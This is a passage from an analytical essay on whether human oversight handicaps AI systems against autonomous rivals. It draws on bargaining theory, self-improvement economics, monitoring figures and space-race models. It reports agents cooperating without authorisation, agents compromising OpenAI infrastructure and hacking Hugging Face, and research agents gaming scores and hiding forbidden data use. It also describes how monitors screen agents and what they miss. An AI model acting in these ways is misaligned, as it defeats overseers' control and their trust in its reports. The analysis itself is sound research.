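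Nobody can copy a utility function out of one of today's language models. Whatever goals a model has depend on billions of numerical weights, which are much harder to read than a short program. An AI can also behave as if it maximises a utility function without containing a function that another AI could find and check. So the existence of such a function doesn't follow from the well-known argument that advanced AIs will behave this way because otherwise someone could lead them through a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

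Dai replied to such objections in the discussion below his 2019 post. He suggested that AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and average the outputs, without writing the goals down. If some AIs couldn't do this, others with more separable goals might outcompete them. AIs without explicit goals could also negotiate over the values of a successor and build it together. He thought people had no equally effective way to coordinate.

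These replies show that easy coordination is possible in principle, but not that it is likely. Software that can copy itself anywhere may be harder to punish for breaking a promise than a person is. If two AIs build a shared successor in the open, each can check the successor's goal more easily, but each must also confirm that the other has handed over all its resources and kept no hidden copy of itself. Hanson argued that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

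If advanced AIs can't verify each other's goals, autonomous systems will have to depend on reputation, much as people do. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) cites a standard result that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who cheats a partner that never forgives gets 3 once and 0 afterwards, while one who keeps cooperating gets 2 every round. Cooperating does at least as well as cheating if each round has at least a one in three chance of being followed by another. An overseen system can build a reputation too, although that reputation would suffer when its overseer changed their mind.

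### Experiments with language models

Language models can read code without proving theorems about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters to make program equilibrium practical.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models understand such programs, using 239 that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. An error rate of about one in eight may be tolerable for small trades, but it would be alarming for an AI about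 to hand over everything it owns.

The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their score, told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponents, and allowed a third group to deceive. Each pair played ten matches in a row, and between matches each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing in two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid.

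All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost some points to exploitation, but not many. Being allowed to deceive gave agents no substantial advantage. The researchers used the average scores to simulate populations in which successful types became more common. In the coin game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix.

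The agents' programs also inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents adapted to how their opponents had played instead, so they seem to have relied heavily on reputation even though the code was available. An earlier study that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite found that transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning didn't settle on cooperation, so transparency may make cooperation possible but not be enough to produce it.

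METR reported in August 2026 that many AI agents had cooperated without authorisation during an evaluation. Duclaux and colleagues note that some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

None of this work compares a coalition of overseen systems with a coalition of autonomous ones. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, no agent needed a person's approval for its program, and no overseer could cancel a deal. Adding a simulated overseer who sometimes cancelled deals would be a fairly easy way to test Dai's concern.

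### When needing approval helps

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to make concessions. Robert Putnam, a political scientist, developed the idea in his 1988 article on "two-level games", in which diplomats negotiate with each other and then need approval at home. If a government can show that its parliament will reject anything less favourable, the other side may have to offer more.

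Suppose a saddle costs a supplier 20 euros to make and is worth 40 to the bicycle factory. If the factory's agent could accept any price up to 40, it might settle at 30. If the supplier knows that the factory's head buyer won't sign for more than 25, it can either sell at 25, still at a profit, or lose the order. But the supplier can try the same tactic. If its manager refuses to sell for less than 28, there is no deal, and both sides lose a trade that would have benefited them. Putnam also noted that a negotiator may make a promise in good faith and be unable to keep it because the people at home refuse, which is close to Dai's worry about corrigible AIs.

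An autonomous system could gain the same bargaining advantage by adopting a rule against paying more than 25 and showing the supplier its code. It would have to convince the supplier that it couldn't remove the rule once talks began. The requirement for the head buyer's signature is easier to believe, at least while suppliers understand companies better than they understand AI systems.

Answering to a legal person can also make promises more credible. Schelling observed that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because few people would otherwise risk lending to it or signing a contract with it. If the purchasing agent orders 1,000 wheels and the head buyer changes her mind, the supplier can sue the factory. With a fully autonomous system that has no owner, the supplier may have nobody to sue, so it might demand payment in advance or refuse to deal with the system. This favours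 overseen systems as long as the systems dealing with them still need courts to enforce contracts and the courts can do so.

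## AI systems that improve AI systems

Self-improvement is the area on Dai's list where a small handicap could do the most damage, because an AI system that does AI research can build a successor that does the research faster. If people have to review each redesign, they delay both that improvement and the later ones that build on it. A fully autonomous system could use each redesign as soon as it was ready.

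Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines *recursive self-improvement* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says this has not happened yet and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### The limit that human work sets

Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue that firms will remove people from fast decisions, also limits research that people do part of. Let people's work take a share h of a project's original time, and let AI do everything else k times as fast. If people and AI work in turn, a project that used to take one year now takes h + (1 − h)/k years, so

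speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

Suppose a project would take people one year on their own. If they do 10% of it and AI does the rest 20 times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145 years, which is 6.9 times faster. If people do only 1%, it goes 16.8 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only 10 times faster in the first case and 100 times faster in the second.

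An autonomous rival escapes this limit only if it doesn't need people. Suppose that, of the 10%, people spend 2 points reviewing the AI's work for safety and 8 points on research that AI can't do yet. A rival that drops the review still needs people for the 8 points, so it goes 8 times as fast as before, compared with 6.9 times for a project that keeps the review, a lead of 16%. Once AI can do all of the research 20 times as fast as people, the reviewed project goes 14.5 times as fast as before and the rival 20.4 times, a lead of about 40%. If AI then became 1,000 times as fast as people and the review still took the same time, the rival would be 21 times as fast as the reviewed project.

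### Oversight and work that AI cannot yet do

One way to separate these two kinds of human work is to ask whom a developer would keep if it cared only about speed. It would keep a scientist who chooses better experiments than the AI does, at least until the AI caught up, but dismiss an official whose only job was to decide whether a finished model is safe to release. Many jobs mix the two kinds of work. For example, a senior researcher who reads an AI's plan may improve it and also notice that it would give the agents access to the whole company network.

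OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose what to work on and which findings to pursue further, and they make the final decision on whether to enlarge, pause or deploy a system. Deciding whether to pause or deploy a system is oversight, whereas choosing between ideas is at least partly research work that AI does badly.

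OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of its researchers' requests to coding agents. Over about six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't report how many interventions corrected a mistake and how many refused something unsafe, though Dai's argument depends on the proportion of each. If most were corrections, as seems likely, a system using the same model without human intervention would have failed at many of these tasks instead of finishing them sooner.

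An experiment in which agents worked almost entirely on their own supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the conference.

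The agents did all the engineering, including fixing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents began with sensible ideas, many of them close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. The researchers also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, and it failed in similar ways.

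The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions like these and how much on raising a measured score, which agents already do well. If raising scores is enough, AI could do without human researchers much sooner. Where it isn't, a system that got rid of its overseers today would lose the people who could tell it that it was on the wrong track.

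### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic has measured its own research on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL0, AI isn't involved. At AL3, it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no human involved. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

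People therefore still supervised the 26%, and the figure doesn't convert directly into a speedup. If AI did 26% of the work in no time and had no effect on the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. AI also speeds up much of the other work, so the true speedup should be higher, but estimates differ widely.

In a survey Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI sped up their labour by a factor of only about 1.55. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's risk report in August found that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but the company didn't yet believe that the speed had doubled.

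OpenAI has mostly measured activity. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less in total than people. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these figures. It expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, as Amdahl's law implies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

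All of these numbers except Redwood Research's come from companies measuring themselves. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and warned that people find it hard to answer surveys about their own productivity accurately. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. If that happened, a developer with light review could pull ahead of a careful one while both still employed many people.

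### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Faster research doesn't necessarily lead to ever faster research, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when it would. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power used for training.

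Their condition uses *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. In their main calculation, progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1.

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. For the last term they use 6.5, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index must make AI research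 about 15% more productive.

They then estimate how much each point has added to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, each point added about 4%.

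Progress therefore doesn't appear to have passed the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent points have probably been worth more than early ones, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They stress that their inputs are very uncertain, especially the middle term. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028 at 60%.

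If an acceleration did begin, how far an overseen system fell behind would depend on whether reviews got shorter as research got faster. If review always added 1% to the time each step took, the overseen system would reach its rival's day-100 level on day 101, no matter how fast both were improving. That one-day lag would leave it 0.3% less efficient than its rival if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, and 50% less efficient if efficiency doubled every day.

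The lag grows much faster if every review takes a fixed time. Say the first redesign takes 100 days, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and people need ten days to review each. Ten redesigns would take about 200 days without review and 300 with it. The AI would finish the tenth redesign in under five hours and then wait ten days for the review.

A system without overseers has delays too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a mathematical model from 2026, includes a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity, which covers the time needed to evaluate, train and deploy a successor. If training a successor took at least 60 days, however good the AI was, a ten-day review would lengthen this delay by at most 17%.

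Computing power could limit how fast AI systems improve AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If agents spend most of their time waiting for experiments, thinking faster helps them little. Better algorithms may also need larger computers before they bring any benefit. In one extreme case the researchers describe, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further algorithmic improvements add nothing until training compute increases. An autonomous system would face the same wait as an overseen one, and overseers could use that time for their reviews.

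AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. If two processes each use half of the computing in training, and AI makes one of them 20 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.9 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts" that end when the unimproved part becomes the bottleneck. A rival that skipped review might gain a lead during a spurt and lose part of it when the spurt ended.

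### What OpenAI's pause cost

A pause delays work more than any other kind of oversight, since work stops while people decide what to do. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is useful evidence because the company published figures on how it used its computers before and after it.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary links the pause to OpenAI's finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some research resumed under stronger controls, and between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for reinforcement learning on Astra, OpenAI's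 most advanced class of model, went to testing the new safeguards.

On 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI imposed a second restriction, allowing work on the model only in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%.

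Most of the machines therefore kept working, but OpenAI presumably had a reason for giving that computing to Astra. If work on the older models was worth less, the company would have lost more than 2% of its progress. The same figures matter for efforts to slow AI by restricting the most dangerous model, because the developer can move the freed computing to its other models.

OpenAI's figures don't show whether competitors gained. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency per year. At that rate, a rival that kept working would improve by about 4% in two weeks, or by about 50% if progress were ten times as fast. OpenAI probably lost less than the 4%, because competitors had to find those improvements and train on them themselves, and OpenAI's other research continued in the meantime.

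Oversight was also only part of the reason for the July pause, which agents caused by getting past the limits that OpenAI had set for them. A developer that had left its agents unsupervised and ignored the breach would have avoided the two-week delay, but it would then have been training its next model on systems that its own agents could break into. The August restriction is a clearer example of oversight putting a developer at a disadvantage, because OpenAI acted on what the model might be able to do, while a rival without overseers would have carried on.

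Companies are reluctant to accept such delays alone. In the paper that described its code-review bottleneck, Anthropic called for a global mechanism that outsiders could verify to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has asked companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. Rules that bind every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of pausing, as a trading halt does for firms on a stock exchange.

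### Using AI to speed up the checking

Overseers can speed up their review of AI research by using the AI that does the research to check it too, as in Christiano's amplification. In the earlier example, where research had become 1,000 times as fast, making the review only five times as fast would cut the rival's lead from 21-fold to fivefold. To reduce the lead to Christiano's 1%, the review would have to become about 2,000 times as fast, and people could do little of it themselves.

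Anthropic already checks most of its agents' work this way. On its most-used internal platform, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. A monitor screened each action before it took effect, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000 of that month's more than a billion decisions. If all the decisions came from these agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. A two-second check would then slow them by 2% or 3%, which is more than Christiano's budget but far less than review by a person would slow them.

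A second system reviews the agents' completed work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Anthropic's reviewers see the transcripts that software ranks as most urgent, whereas Christiano's counterfactual oversight would give them a random sample. A problem that the software misses may therefore never reach them. The published figures don't include how many problems the software misses.

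Oversight also takes computing power away from other research. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing, and about 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. According to the Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, so the safety share may be somewhat higher. An autonomous developer would also need reliable agents and would have to do some of the same work, so not all of this is a handicap.

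AI might also find ways to make models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get round a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, and receive a score on several tests. Each test was scored by how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed, so a method that raised a model from 60% to 80% had closed half the gap. If a method failed to improve the result on any one test, its overall score was zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

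The best methods worked on all ten faults. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

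That comparison favors the agents. They could try a method, look at its score and improve it, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also excluded 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, and others hid that they had used forbidden test data.

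The experiment shows that AI can quickly repair faults that people already know how to measure. Overseers of a much more capable system would also have to find faults that nobody has a test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that finding these faults will be hard to hand over to AI. The paper warns that AI could produce research that is convincing but wrong, even when it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

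People have to judge whether a powerful model is dangerous from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, because releasing it to find out would be unsafe. Human judgement about such evidence can be consistently wrong. If AI systems do this research and are trained to satisfy human reviewers, the training would remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the rest. The AI systems' studies may also share mistakes. If ten independent studies each had a 20% chance of missing a danger, the chance that all ten missed it would be about one in ten million, but it could be as high as 20% if they all relied on the same assumption.

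Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities research has much less of this problem, because developers can train a model and measure its score straight away. If they are right, AI will speed up building new models more than it speeds up checking them, and an overseen developer will spend a larger share of its time on checking. This is still a prediction, because nobody has yet timed both kinds of research in the same company while AI took over more of each.

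### Whether a system can trust its successor

A fully autonomous system that cares about its goal also has to check its successors, because a more capable one with a different goal would be disastrous for it. It has to predict how that successor will behave in situations that can't be tested safely. People face the same problem in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, where each generation of AI supplies the evidence that the next one is safe to use.

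Errors can build up over generations. If each system had a 99% chance of passing its goal on intact, the goal would have about an 82% chance of surviving 20 redesigns. A cautious system might therefore test its successor for a long time before handing over, and would lose time much as an overseen system does while people review it.

An autonomous system would have some advantages in preserving its goals through a redesign. It could put thousands of copies of itself to work on the problem, and it wouldn't have to explain the answer to a person. Dai also thought that complex human values would be harder to preserve than a goal like making paperclips. Both autonomous and overseen systems could put off the problem by designing faster chips or running more copies of themselves. Neither requires a redesign, so human overseers would have less to review.

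The need for trust slows down only those systems that try to preserve their goals. An AI without that aim could skip testing its successors. Its descendants might end up with quite different goals, but they would still compete with people for resources. They would also inherit any faults the tests would have caught, some of which could make them worse at research. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude worked without people, so there is no evidence yet of how carefully an autonomous system would check its successor, or how long that would take.

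## Whether a handicap decides a race for resources

How much a handicap costs in a long race depends on whether the slower side falls behind once or keeps falling behind. Suppose the bicycle factory and an autonomous rival start with the same capital and reinvest everything they earn. If the factory spends 1% of its capital on setting up oversight and then grows as fast as the rival, it will stay at 99% of the rival's size. If it starts late, by a tenth of the time the rival takes to double, it will stay at 93%. But if oversight makes the factory grow 1% more slowly, the gap keeps widening. After the rival has doubled n times, the factory's relative size is

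2^(0.99n) / 2^n = 2^(−0.01n).

| Handicap | Relative size after 10 rival doublings | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of capital, paid once | 99% | 99% |
| Start delayed by a tenth of a doubling | 93% | 93% |
| Growth 1% slower | 93% | 50% |
| Growth 10% slower | 50% | 0.1% |

The effect of the 1% cost depends heavily on what it is a percentage of. Say capital grows by 10% a year. If oversight takes 1% of each year's income, growth falls to 9.9%, which is 1% slower. If it takes 1% of the capital itself every year, growth falls to 9%, which is 10% slower. If the factory starts with 100 units of capital and instead pays a fixed 1 unit a year for oversight, that payment soon becomes trivial relative to its capital. But the factory also loses the returns that the early payments would have kept earning, so its size eventually settles at 90% of the rival's.

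The economy can double only a limited number of times more. In the thread where he answered Dai, Christiano guessed that 200 years' worth of thinking might bring five to ten more doublings. People now use about 20 trillion watts and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶, so energy use within the solar system could double at most about 44 times. By the time its rival had completed those 44 doublings, a side that grew 1% more slowly would be about 74% of the rival's size, while one that grew half as fast would be tiny by comparison.

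Beyond the solar system, travel time limits growth. If a civilisation spreads in every direction at a constant speed, the volume it fills grows with the cube of both speed and time, so one that spreads 1% more slowly fills 97% as much in the same time, provided nobody blocks it.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is a reason to expect that people could keep their share of influence. He imagined that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and able to do what it does, every group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people should keep 99% of the total. The influence has to be *flexible*, meaning that people can decide later what to do with it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants paperclips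 and a group of people who want something else can buy the same chips and build the same power stations until they start using them for those different goals.

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' actions determine how they divide a fixed total, so one player can gain only if others lose. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions also swaps their shares. Suppose one of the hundred players in a symmetric game is hostile, and the other 99 know what policy it follows. If each of the 99 independently follows that policy too, then by symmetry every player expects a hundredth of the total.

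The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players can form only one group as large as an opponent with 40%, with some players left over, so the theorem guarantees it only half of the total. It guarantees minorities nothing. Taylor describes a game in which everyone who picks the most popular action shares the whole prize. If a majority secretly agrees on one of 1,000 actions at random, each outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of picking it too and sharing the prize. If overseen systems controlled less than half of the world's resources, this argument would no longer apply to them.

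Real competitors also have to know which strategy to copy and how to adapt it to their own position. One reader of Christiano's post compared this to a duel in which a cowboy plans to copy his opponent's strategy of shooting first. Christiano meant that people's own AI would search for good strategies in the same way as the unaligned AI and find them at about the same time, without having to watch and imitate it.

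That requires people to have an AI that searches equally well, which Dai doubts. Taylor assumes that the players are equal, so her theorem can't show that oversight is only a small handicap. It does suggest that if the handicap is small, having different goals from a rival is not by itself a disadvantage. Christiano thought the assumption of equality was most likely to fail because people could build capable AI but not aligned AI.

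### Strategies an overseer would refuse

Christiano listed people's physical fragility, their openness to persuasion and the ability of AI systems to form coalitions, as well as some failures that come from what people are willing to do, such as recklessness. A game from a later online discussion of his assumption shows how recklessness can beat caution. Only one of two players, A and B, can win. A assigns a value of 3 to its own victory, 2 to B's, and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. B assigns 3 to its own victory and 0 to everything else. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing the disaster. If A passes, B has the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

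B would press the button, since 60% is better than 50%. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. B wins without taking any risk, because A would rather live in B's world than risk having no world. An overseer with A's preferences would refuse to approve pressing the button, and a rival that knew this could exploit it.

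Bargaining can have the same problem. In Christiano's example, agents with 1% of the world's resources threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. If the probability that they would carry out the threat is p, the majority can expect to keep 99 × (1 − p)% of the resources by refusing. Giving in leaves it with 50%, which is better only if p is above about 49%. If the agents demanded only 10%, giving in would be better at any p above about 9%, so smaller demands are harder to refuse. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem was. The threat is more believable from a system that doesn't need human approval, because most people would refuse to approve carrying it out.

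People also spend resources on things other than influence. Christiano considered a case where the AI uses its whole 1% of resources to gain long-run influence, while people use only a tenth of their 99%. The AI would then have about 9% of the influence (1 unit to their 9.9). He expected this to be a one-time loss, because people who care about the distant future would go on investing as fast as the AI. Dai found this too glib, because if people would put much more weight on the long run after careful thought, they could lose much of the universe's potential value even from a one-time loss.

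The loss also compounds if everybody spends a little. If all of humanity reinvested 90% of its income and enjoyed the rest, it would grow 10% more slowly than an AI that reinvested everything. But a benign autonomous system that spent part of its income on people would also grow more slowly, even if it never consulted them.

### What the user would want on reflection

Dai's broader objection is that an act-based agent isn't built for long-term planning. An unaligned AI can start from its final goal and work out what it needs now. If an act-based agent leaves that work to its user, it will miss whatever she misses, such as a technology that takes thirty years to develop or a location that will matter later. Dai compared her to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. She may know that its position is improving, but she can't do anything about it unless she lets a program of her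 own, one that simply tries to win, choose every move.

Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to think of the plan. She might want her agent to make money and keep her in control of the profits, or to acquire influence that she can use later. These preferences concern the near future, but the agent should again go by what she would want on reflection. If she would conclude that the resources her rivals are gathering are more useful than her own, the agent should gather those resources, even if she has never heard of them.

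Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences to argue that act-based agents are safe and on broad ones to argue that they can compete. Christiano had earlier described an agent that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. Those preferences are much narrower than a preference for gaining influence over the future. Christiano answered that such an agent was only a component, to be used in the distillation step of his training plan. The finished system would learn from a smarter overseer, who would value resources in light of everything the unaligned AIs knew.

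This answers the chess example if the plan works, but it gives the agent more to learn. Dai pointed out that an agent might correctly learn that its user wants to be able to correct it, and still be wrong about how she would reflect. It could also start from a mistaken model of her mind. Christiano agreed that the agent still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said he mainly expected failure there. People could test some of the agent's predictions by thinking at length about a sample of decisions, as counterfactual oversight requires, but not its predictions about questions that would take them centuries to settle.

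### Delay for everyone

A short delay in colonising space loses very little if nobody else is racing. Christiano observed that human decisions might change the date of colonisation by decades, while the relevant astronomical changes take billions of years. The expansion of the universe gradually carries distant galaxies out of reach. If it puts about one galaxy a year out of reach, a fifty-year delay loses fifty out of several billion.

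*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how many bright galaxies self-copying probes from Earth could reach: 116 million at 50% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and about 4.1 billion at 99%. Speed matters far more than the starting date. If waiting a century allowed people to launch at 99% instead of 80%, they would lose about a hundred galaxies to the delay and gain more than three billion from the extra speed.

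Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins by dismantling Mercury and turning it into solar collectors around the Sun, which they estimate would take 31 years if machines did all the work. Launching probes to every reachable galaxy would then use at most six hours of the Sun's energy if each probe delivered a 30-gram payload. These figures assume technology that doesn't exist, including tiny machines that can build copies of themselves from an asteroid. With a 500-ton payload, which they treat as an upper limit, the launches would use between about 750 and 11,400 years of the Sun's energy, depending on the rocket.

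This would make carrying living overseers a handicap, since a ship with a human crew would weigh thousands of tons, while a rival could send a 30-gram probe. People could not supervise the probes from home either. According to Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, if a civilisation expands faster than about 26% of the speed of light, most of the volume it eventually occupies will never be able to send a signal to its home galaxy.

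An overseen probe would have to carry its overseers' judgement. If people could run as software, the overseers could travel on the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of diamond could in theory store the brain connections of everyone in Britain. Otherwise, people would have to train the probes before launch and accept that they couldn't correct most of them later. Such probes would lose little speed, but they would be overseen only in the sense that people had once evaluated them.

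### Delay behind a rival

Arriving late matters more if someone else has already taken the galaxy. In a paper about alien civilisations, Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic conclude that early civilisations have a far greater chance of colonising space and pre-empting later ones. If both sides travel at the same speed and whoever arrives first keeps everything, a side that launches one day late could lose every galaxy.

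Over such distances, though, a tiny difference in speed can make up for a late start. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a probe travelling at 99% of light speed takes about a billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away. A probe that leaves ten years later will catch up if it is one part in 100 million faster. One that is 1% slower will arrive ten million years late. A few years of human deliberation before launch would therefore matter less than having engines that remain worse than the rival's. But the rival can also try to go faster.

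*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes colonists who settle around a star, grow, and launch new "seeds" towards more distant stars. It argues that if nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, competition will leave only those whose strategies give the highest sustainable average speed near the leading edge. Colonists who stop to think, or to build something they enjoy, fall behind.

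A simple model shows how much the race can waste. Two sides each own half of one galaxy and can burn any part of it to compete for another, which they divide in proportion to what they burn. Each side does best by burning half of what it has. They then split the new galaxy equally, so each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split it without burning anything, each would have a whole one.

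A deal is impossible with a rival that doesn't want to keep any resources. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such value systems "locust-like" because they aim only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If one side in the model is a locust and burns its whole half, the other side does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy, which gets it 29% of the new galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. A paperclip maximiser would agree to stop the waste, since it wants the material for paperclips. Carlsmith therefore separates wasteful races, which agreements can prevent, from conflicts in which one side's values give it an advantage that the other can't copy.

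The model assumes that burning more resources always wins more of them. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures suggest that the gains are limited, because their probes fly directly to distant galaxies and don't have to refuel at each star along the way. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of light speed also takes about three and a half times as much energy, and by their equations it would bring about a third more galaxies within reach, because a faster probe loses less of its speed to the expansion of the universe. Even a probe traveling at the speed of light could reach only about 56% more galaxies than one at 99%. For a nearer galaxy, the faster probe would arrive only about 1% sooner, but on a billion-year trip that is a lead of about 10 million years, which is enough to decide who gets there first.

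### Whether defence beats attack

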